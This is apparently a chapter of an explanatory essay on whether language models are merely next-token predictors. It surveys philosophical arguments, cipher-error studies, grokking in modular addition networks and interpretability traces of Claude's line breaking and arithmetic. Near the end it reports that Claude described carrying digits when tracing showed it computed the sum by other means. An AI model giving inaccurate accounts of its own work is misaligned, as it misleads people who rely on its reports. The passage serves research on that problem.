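The phrase "predicts the next token" also doesn't limit how complicated the method can be, because some text is harder to predict than other text. If a mathematics exam in the training data ends with an answer key, a network can lower its loss slightly by giving more probability to small whole numbers, and much more by working out the answers. Training might produce either method.

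### Learning from form alone

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued much more carefully that training limits what a system can learn in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). They distinguished the form of a language, its marks or sounds, from its meaning, which they defined as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate. What speakers intend usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn how forms relate to intentions, because plain text contains only the forms.

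In their best-known illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one castaway will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that castaway's place. Small talk goes well until the other castaway reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller also imagined a model that had learned from all the Java programs on GitHub without seeing what any program outputs. They saw no reason to expect it could run one.

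This argument does not imply that the system is simple, since the octopus is supposed to be brilliant. It also has little to do with next-token prediction, because any other way of learning from the same text would meet the same obstacle. Its weak point is the premise that text supplies only form. Sentences about bears, sticks and weapons are related to one another in some of the same ways as the things themselves, and a good enough learner might make use of that. The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, expect much of the debate to depend on whether one accepts distributional semantics, roughly the view that a word's meaning lies in the words it appears with.

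Bender and Koller also drew a testable conclusion about what language models can do. They gave the words "Three plus five equals" to GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and it failed to complete the sum. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared the same year as their paper, had also learned only by predicting tokens, yet it added two-digit numbers almost without error when its prompt contained a few solved examples. One can still deny that GPT-3 understood the numbers, but Bender and Koller were wrong to infer that a model trained only on form could not add.

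In 2021 Bender returned to the subject in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", written with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell, the critic of the *60 Minutes* report on Bengali, signed with a pseudonym. Most of the paper is about the problems with ever larger models, such as the energy they use and the prejudices in training data that nobody can check. It also warns that people readily see a mind behind fluent text. The passage that gave the paper its title describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning.

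Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish "stochastic parrot" from "just a next-token predictor", though people often treat them as the same charge. They do so because a system that predicts tokens might in principle be sensitive to meaning, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting words. The parrot passage itself makes a claim about meaning, which depends on the argument from form, and a claim about mechanism, which is that a model stitches together sequences it has seen. To check the claim about mechanism, somebody has to look inside a model or devise tests that would expose the stitching, and the 2021 paper did not look inside one.

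### The case against "only"

In "A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models" (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the step from "next-token predictor" to "incapable" the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system cannot have some ability because its operations can be described in simpler terms. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, yet it produces harmony. Millière and Buckner add that such an argument works only if somebody shows that a system that fits the simpler description could not have the ability. Bender and Koller at least tried to show this, so the criticism applies less to them than to people who just repeat the description.

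Grzankowski and colleagues ask why anyone would call a language model just a next-token predictor, when it multiplies and adds numbers and could equally be called just a number cruncher. Nobody calls it that, because developers adjusted the arithmetic to predict tokens. After the main stage of training, though, companies adjust it again, using fine-tuning and people's ratings of the answers to make the models more helpful. The philosophers compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its manufacturer added colours and moulds. But they still count WD-40 as just a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because there is little sign that the company has changed the formula for that purpose.

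This argument about what to call a language model oddly implies that a model is "just a next-token predictor" before fine-tuning, even though it has already learned grammar and arithmetic by then.

Their other argument is that token prediction cannot explain what a particular model knows. Suppose one model is good at questions about baseball and another gives good baking advice. Both predict tokens, so this cannot be why the baseball model knows who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. The loss alone cannot explain the difference, but anyone who knew the training data could explain it at once. The example therefore suggests that we need to know more about a model's training than its loss.

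Grzankowski and colleagues make a stronger argument with an analogy from biology. On the "gene's-eye view", which Richard Dawkins made popular, natural selection acts only on genes, and organisms are the means by which genes get copied. Critics replied that genes have effects only as parts of a working genome and organism, so an account of copying leaves out the organisation that determines which copies survive. Grzankowski and colleagues think that "just next-token prediction" leaves out something similar. It describes how a model assembles a paragraph, one token after another, but not the learned relations among tokens that make the paragraph a sensible answer. They do not say what those relations are in any actual model, so their own explanation is also incomplete.

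Even the people they criticise may not hold the simple view. Their main example, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, called it an engineering fact that next-token prediction is what a language model does. But he found it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

How a company deploys a model also affects how well it performs. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites GeneGPT, a language model that can query online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. GeneGPT still produces its queries by predicting tokens, but nobody could have worked out its score from that fact.

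Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the argument in February 2026 with *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He thinks it confuses levels of optimisation. A company wants profit, so it writes a learning algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the network to predict tokens, which produces internal structures that the network uses to answer questions. Each level exists because of the one above it, but the goal at one level need not appear in how the next one works. For example, natural selection shaped people to survive and reproduce, but they don't think about either while solving an equation.

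The levels argument is a good reply to "only", but it does not show that the inside of a model resembles human thought, which Alexander goes on to suggest. He accepts that strange low-level algorithms run on the neurons or weights, but he writes that the thought processes above these look like "good, normal thinking" in people and AIs alike, and gives carrying the one as an example. Whether they do depends on the particular structures that training produced, and Claude, for one, does not add numbers by the method taught in schools. Alexander turns to a study of line breaks for evidence of what those structures can be like.

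### How a Claude model breaks a line

Old emails, program code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. A model trained on many of them will also break its lines at the right places by predicting a newline token, which is plainly next-token prediction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic worked out much of how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

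The task is harder than it looks because the model receives only a list of integers, one for each token, which doesn't show how many characters a token has. In one of the test prompts, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line has reached 42 characters with the words "also called". If the sentence is about the element with atomic number 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters, and the model writes it. If the sentence is about element 13, the next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model starts a new line. The model therefore needs the number of characters on the current line, the length of a word it has not yet written, and the line width, which it can only infer from earlier lines.

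To find the character count, the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each token. They then averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie on a curve that twists through six dimensions, rather like a coiled spring. A straight-line fit still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, which could wrongly suggest that the count is stored as a quantity that simply rises as the line fills up.

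The curve is useful because it keeps neighbouring counts apart without needing very large numbers or many dimensions. If the counts lay along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart or the numbers for long lines would have to be very large. If each count had its own dimension, counting would take up 150 dimensions, whereas the curve needs only a few.

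The network builds this count with attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the first layer, several heads in effect multiply the number of tokens since the last newline by about four, the average number of characters in a token, then correct for longer and shorter tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

The network must then compare the count with the line width, which it represents at the newline tokens on a similar curve. The directions for a count and for the same width normally have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 at most, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Certain attention heads rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the similarity rises to nearly 1. Such a head responds strongly when the line is almost full, whatever the line width is. A single head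 would be ambiguous, since one of them gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left.

Layers near the end of the network represent the space left on the line and the length of the expected next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues tried such a boundary on real text, it scored 0.91 at telling newlines from other tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

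An elegant description can still be wrong, as the straight-line fit shows, so the researchers tested theirs by changing the model's activity. When they deleted the directions that hold the count, the model's predictions became much worse where a newline came next and hardly changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" prompt, they also replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts. Changing the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a newline.

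A further test changed only the text of the prompt. The researchers had noticed that some of the counting heads also respond to the characters @@. In git diffs, which record changes to a file, these characters mark a point from which a line count might sensibly start. When the researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads drew on the @@ as well as the previous newline, and the model no longer predicted a newline. The researchers compared @@ with 180 pairs of characters. Most left a newline as the most likely next token, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly pairs that are common in code.

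The account is incomplete because Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or what it does when a word consists of more than one token. A tidy curve may also matter less in other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the fifth layer of a language model represents the character count as a helix. Deleting the helix had little effect within the usual range of line widths but increased the errors on wider lines. Extra training on line breaking left an average error of 4.6 characters and brought the counts hardly any closer to an ideal helix. Extra training aimed at the helix itself brought them closer but left a larger error of 7.3 characters.

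Someone who knew only the loss and the data could have predicted part of Haiku's method, because any system that places newlines correctly must use the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the next word. But they would have had no reason to expect a rotating curve rather than an ordinary counter, let alone that @@ would disrupt it. Even with full access to the network, the researchers made little progress at first, partly because they were looking for quantities that it did not represent cleanly. Their results don't settle whether Haiku understands what aluminum is, but "stitching together sequences" is a poor description of what the network does in this task.

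### Errors predicted from the objective

Reasoning from the training objective works better for predicting behaviour. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the problem that language models were trained to solve, predicting each word from the words before it (autoregression), to predict which tasks would be hard for them. They predicted, for example, that models would do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant.

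A shift cipher is such a task. It moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Bayes' rule relates the probability of an answer to two other quantities:

p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) · p(output)

Only one plain text can have produced a given coded message. For that text p(input | output) is 1, and for every other text it is 0, so it should not matter how common the sentence is in ordinary writing, which is p(output). But a network's estimates are rarely perfect, and if it gives a near miss some probability, the more common sentence can come out ahead. Suppose the network estimates that the coded message is 20 times as likely to result from "their names were chanted" as from "their names were changed", but that the "changed" sentence is 1,000 times as likely in ordinary English. Then "changed" comes out ahead by 50 to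 1. GPT-4 did make this mistake, and it also decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own".

To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They made less probable versions by having another language model replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They then shuffled most of the words in these versions to make very improbable sentences ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). They encoded every sentence by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet and asked models to decode them. GPT-4 got 51% of the news sentences exactly right but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Shuffling doesn't change the words, so unfamiliar words cannot explain the whole difference.

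They also predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. The shifts that appear most often on the internet are 1, 3 and 13. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would be unlikely to fail at 2. When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead. For example, it decoded a message about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be".

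The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extended the tests to five models from four companies. Across five tasks, the probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect in all but two cases. One exception was Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it got everything wrong.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had also trained, using reinforcement learning, to work through problems in writing before answering. o1 was a good test because this extra training had a different objective. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 was much better at ciphers, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% on the most probable answers to 47% on the least probable. It also tended to write more before giving an improbable answer. The gap between common and rare tasks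 had mostly closed, but it reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to put a list in reverse alphabetical order when every word began with the letter i.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran a smaller test with English words and made-up ones. With a shift of 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o decoded all 25 English texts and 28% of the nonsense texts. They attribute this to memorised examples, which fits the perfect score at 3, the shift Caesar used. It fits less well with GPT-4o's slightly better score on nonsense at a shift of 6, although with 25 texts that difference may be chance. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, often treated its decoded nonsense as a likely mistake because it was not English, and ran out of space before giving an answer. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did much the same with the one nonsense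 text it had to decode, but still gave the right answer. It failed all five times to encode the same text, usually by getting a letter or two wrong or out of order.

These accuracies come from models that are now old, and they are weak evidence of what a current system can do with a cipher. Even GPT-4o, when Musawi and Lu asked it to write a program for the task, wrote code that worked every time they ran it. McCoy and colleagues claimed that some answers would be harder than others for a given model, not that language models cannot decode ciphers. Their claim can remain true even after models improve greatly, as it did with o1.

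### Why the prediction does not reach the mechanism

The claims about bears and sums used facts about training to conclude what a model can never do, and the one about sums was proved wrong within the year. *Embers* instead used training to predict which errors are more likely, and its predictions held up across several models and a change in training methods. Anyone who relies on a model can use these predictions, for example by checking an unusual surname in a document more carefully than a stock phrase. But knowing the loss was not enough to make them. To predict which shifts would be easy, McCoy and colleagues also had to count how often each one appears in a large collection of web text. Even then, they could not explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common in that collection. They suggested that GPT-4's training data, which they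 could not see, might have been different.

McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to analyse the problem the network has to solve. They say plainly that they are not describing a mechanism, so they do not claim that the network computes the two factors and multiplies them. The neuroscientist David Marr called analysis of the problem itself the computational level, as distinct from the algorithm that solves the problem and the hardware that runs it. An explanation at that level can fit many algorithms. In the journal version, McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. Because so many possible systems would make these errors, seeing a model make them does little to show which kind of system it is.

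Claude 3, like every other model McCoy and colleagues tested except Gemini 1.0, did especially well with a shift of 13. Unlike the others, it also did well with some rare shifts, which they took as a sign that it had a more general way of decoding. Claude 3 and GPT-4 were both trained mostly to predict the next token, yet the scores are good evidence that they decode differently. To learn what Claude 3 does with the letters, someone would have to study the model itself.

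## A small network that taught itself modular addition

The researchers who tested GPT-4 on ciphers could not see its training data. If a network is small enough and its task simple enough, people can know everything about its training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues wrote the whole training procedure for such a network and generated all its data, but they still needed a good deal of work to find out what the network had learned.

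The task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Nanda and colleagues in effect used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The network received two numbers, a and b, and had to output (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the right answer is 37.

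### The setup and the delay

The network was a transformer, the architecture that language models use, but it had only one layer. It received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 38 comes after 37. For each symbol it had an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values. Four attention heads combined information from the two embeddings, and 512 simple units called neurons processed the result. The network then scored each of the 113 possible answers, and its answer was the one with the highest score. In total, it had about 227,000 weights.

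There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and kept the rest for testing. They used a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep lowering the loss. They trained the network for 40,000 steps, using all the training pairs at every step.

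The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 steps, but it did badly on unseen pairs until about 10,000 steps, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and called them grokking. Google PAIR, a research group that has published a guide to the subject, calls modular addition the fruit fly of grokking because so many researchers use it to study the effect.

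### Numbers as angles

By then the network could no longer be relying on a memorised list, since it correctly added pairs that were not in its training data. Nanda and colleagues found that it was using trigonometry.

The network places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a sits at k·a/113 of a full turn from the starting point. With k = 1, the numbers go round the circle in order. With k = 14, each number sits 14/113 of a turn past the previous one, and the nearest neighbours on the circle are numbers that differ by 8. The embedding stores the position as cos(w_k·a) and sin(w_k·a), where w_k = 2πk/113.

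The network then adds the two angles, α = w_k·a and β = w_k·b, by multiplying and adding these values, according to identities taught in school:

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α·cos β + cos α·sin β

The wrapping round takes care of itself, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it was. Finally, the network compares the result with the angle γ = w_k·c of each possible answer c by computing

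cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β)·cos γ + sin(α + β)·sin γ

This equals cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network computes this for several frequencies at once and adds the results, and its answer is the c with the highest total.

Take 100 + 50 with k = 14. The number 100 sits 12 full turns and 44/113 of another turn from the start, which is an angle of 140.2°, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640. The number 50 sits at 70.1°, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940. The identities give

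cosine of the sum: (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sine of the sum: (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, which is where 37 sits on this circle.

One circle isn't enough to separate the candidates reliably, however. The number 45 is only 3.2° away from 37, so it scores 0.998 instead of 1, and a slight inaccuracy could put it ahead. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The following table shows how these separate the candidates if all five count equally, though the actual network weights some more than others.

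| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The next-highest totals are about half as large and belong to 53 and 21, each 16 away from the right answer. The number 38 gets one of the lower totals, even though it is off by only 1.

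Most of the computation can be traced to particular parts of the network. The identities require multiplying a value computed from a by a value computed from b, and attention heads are suited to this because they multiply the information they move by an attention weight. Two of the four heads compute such products. The other two scale up the embeddings, perhaps because weight decay keeps the embedding weights small.

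### Checking the account

Nanda and colleagues first suspected trigonometry because the network's internal activity rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. They applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings to break them down into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to a significant extent, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. They also compared the formula with the network's scores for every possible answer to every pair of inputs, more than 1.4 million scores in all. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in those scores.

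Stronger evidence came from changing the network. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five key frequencies from its scores, the loss rose sharply, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they instead blocked the ten directions in the network's activity that carry the cosines and sines of the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

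They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each containing waves of a single frequency. Loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. The other 79 neurons lack a formula that good, but few accounts of any neural network have passed such severe tests.

The account also explained the delay. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the key frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 steps, the network did not need these frequencies because it was memorising. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it depended on them more and more, although its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Then, up to about step 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped suddenly during this last stage, after the network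 had already learned the algorithm.

Weight decay seems to drive this because the algorithm can do the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or some other restraint on the network. The network generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 steps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one. From this they correctly predicted that a network could also revert from generalising to memorising.

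Researchers disagree somewhat about when the algorithm first appears. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives evidence that grokking refines an algorithm that is already there. It describes simpler networks, without attention, that got only 0.40% of sums right because their training data contained so many wrong answers. The angles in their weights still fitted together almost correctly, and idealised networks built from those angles got 95.8% of sums right.

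Nanda and colleagues could have recorded all 227,000 weights at every step without seeing any of this. To measure the algorithm's growth, they first had to know which frequencies to look for, which they learned from the finished network. Even with these measures, they could not predict when the jump would happen.

### Other seeds, other frequencies

Nanda and colleagues repeated the main run with four other random seeds. All the networks learned the same algorithm but used different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31; another used 40, 44 and 53; a third used 31, 45, 49 and 52; and the last used 17, 32, 42 and 51. The jump in accuracy also came at different times.

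A mathematician could have expected the frequencies to vary. Because 113 is prime, multiplying the numbers from 0 to 112 by 14 and taking remainders after division by 113 only rearranges them, and every correct sum remains correct. This rearrangement turns a network that uses one set of frequencies into an equally good network that uses another. No frequency therefore suits the task better than any other, and the seed determines which ones the network uses, much as the starting point determined which pair of weights the two-weight network ended with. Even someone who knew this before training would not have known which five circles to look for.

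The trigonometric method itself is harder to attribute to chance. Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of data, the number of layers and the prime, and every network trained with weight decay that generalised used some version of the method. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls it natural to solve modular addition with Fourier transforms. Perhaps a good mathematician who thought about the task long enough would have guessed the method. But a second group soon found that a modest change to the architecture leads to a different method.

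### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar one-layer networks to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to weight the two numbers equally. Both learned to add without errors and arranged the numbers in circles. The network with ordinary attention used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. The other used a method they named the Pizza.

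A clock face shows how the Pizza works. Suppose you draw a straight line from 10 to 3 and mark its midpoint, then do the same for 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and 5 and 8. Each pair adds up to 1 on the clock, and all the midpoints lie on a single line through the centre, which meets the rim halfway between 12 and 1. Each of the twelve sums has its own line, so the network can find the answer by averaging the two positions and identifying which line the midpoint is on. The Pizza gets its name from the slices these lines cut the circle into.

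Averaging requires no multiplication, which suits a network with fixed attention. The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, so the network has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and its neurons compute absolute values easily. Zhong and colleagues listed the neurons' outputs for all possible inputs and used them to establish that the neurons double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that this method treats the layer of neurons as a black box, and argues that the layer does numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up many samples.

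The Pizza has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock face, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but many are nearly so, and their midpoints are too close to the centre to give a clear signal. The two methods therefore give different scores:

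Clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

In the Pizza method, the score for the right answer depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the networks apart. When they kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. That circle alone gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, while three circles together gave it for 91.4%. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are often closer together on another, so combining circles can correct errors that each makes alone.

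They then trained networks at settings ranging from fixed to ordinary attention. The networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Each setting is technically a different training procedure, but the task and the loss stayed the same, so knowing only those two would not have told anyone which method a network used. Someone who also knew the architecture could have predicted that a network with fixed attention would avoid the Clock, because the Clock needs attention to perform multiplication. Predicting the Pizza would have been harder, because nobody had described it before Zhong and colleagues found it in a trained network.

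Many of their networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later.

### One algorithm after all?

The Clock and the Pizza may be versions of the same algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks using either one, as well as plain networks without attention, carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

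The centuries-old theorem breaks a large problem into small ones. The remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90, because 7 × 13 = 91. If the first remainder is 3, the number is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, the number is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets.

A prime such as 113 cannot be broken up like this, but the circles do something similar. For 100 + 50, the circle with k = 14 gives high scores to 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53, which are 8 apart. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. The circle with k = 35 gives high scores to 37 and numbers that differ from it by 42, but a very low score to 45. Only 37 scores high on every circle. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if the neurons follow simple waves, randomly chosen frequencies are enough to make the right answer stand out when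 their number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies grew this way in their experiments.

The experiments included Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks with one to four layers, trained with many seeds and settings and with some moduli that were not prime. In the first layer, almost all neurons followed a single wave, and replacing them with exact waves did not reduce accuracy. Describing the later layers of the transformers took a somewhat more complicated formula. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that split the numbers exactly as the theorem requires.

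If McCracken and colleagues are right, modular addition is much weaker evidence that one task leads to a variety of algorithms. They compare the networks to programs that search a set of connected points by the same standard method but use one of two data structures, so the compiled programs differ. The shared method may be the best answer to the general question of how these networks add. But predicting which sums will fail when part of a network is damaged still requires distinguishing the Clock from the Pizza, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

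*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the trigonometric account to other mathematical groups, including the ways of reordering a list, and reported a single general algorithm for all of them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined networks trained to combine reorderings of five and six items and found that they used cosets, which are sets of related reorderings, instead. The paper recommends treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly. McCracken and colleagues regard the 2023 claim of a single algorithm as refuted. They believe their own account covers reorderings as well, but they have not tested the many groups that lie between modular addition and reorderings.

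Work from 2026 describes the same calculations in other terms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* finds that two-layer networks compute a kind of majority vote among frequencies, which roughly matches the idea of overlapping sets. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* reports the shared algorithm only as a claim by McCracken and colleagues.

Even if networks shared an algorithm, people might not be able to work it out from the training procedure. McCracken and colleagues used number theory to predict that networks would learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. Early results seemed to confirm this, but the researchers then noticed that many networks had learned only one frequency that fitted the theorem, along with others that did not, so they revised their theory. Earlier work had shown that plain one-layer networks use about half as many frequencies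 as there are numbers. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a trainable embedding cuts this to a handful. They do not know why, and they wonder whether the networks are doing something that everyone has missed.

### From a toy to a language model

One objection is that a one-layer network trained on a single simple task shows little about large models. Google PAIR, which reverse-engineered a similar network, noted that it was not yet clear how to apply the techniques to the largest models. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further, arguing that complex systems cannot easily be reduced to simple mechanisms and that scientists do better to study their higher-level properties. The forum post *the pea the mouse and the llm* defends toy problems as the field's equivalent of the peas and mice of genetics. Researchers know what a network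 trained on a toy problem should compute, and they can sometimes trace its entire computation.

The objection is a good one against anyone who expects large models to be as easy to analyse as this network. Nanda and colleagues wrote that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures work only for small networks on one task. The objection is weaker against the claim that knowing the training procedure is not the same as knowing the learned algorithm. The small network was a favourable case for people who doubt that claim, because it had few weights, complete data and a task that everyone understood, and developers of language models have none of these advantages.

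Some of what researchers learned from the small network also applies to language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three medium-sized language models and found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a position round a circle with a position along a line. They propose that the models add by a version of the Clock, and support this with experiments in which they changed the models' internal activity. The circles appeared even though nobody had trained these models specifically to add and ordinary addition does not wrap round.

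In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use, works out 36 + 59. Gurnee and colleagues later explained the same model's line breaks. To trace the addition, they approximated the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and followed the connections between the active features. The model's method differs from both the Clock and the method taught in schools.

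The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path used only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, but here the model seemed to look up the result in a memorised table.

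The model also used the same table when it wasn't given an explicit sum. One prompt cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active again. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model changed its prediction to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 plus 9 does.

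The evidence for Claude's method is less complete than the evidence for the small network's. Lindsey and colleagues say their technique gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the model does. They do not know how the model recognises that a journal reference calls for addition. Newer models may add differently.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the model's activity for this conversation too and found the same two paths. Claude was right that it had added 6 and 9, but it had used an estimate of the total instead of carrying the 1, and its answer left the estimate out. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and learned to explain addition by separate processes. Its explanations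 imitate those in its training data, which people wrote to describe how people add.

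## Models trained on data whose law was known

Nobody knows a law that generates human writing, so nobody can compare one with what a language model has learned. People can make this comparison with simulated data because they wrote the law that generated it. One would naturally expect a network that predicts such data well to have learned the law. The hope that AI will discover new laws of nature in scientific measurements depends on much the same expectation.

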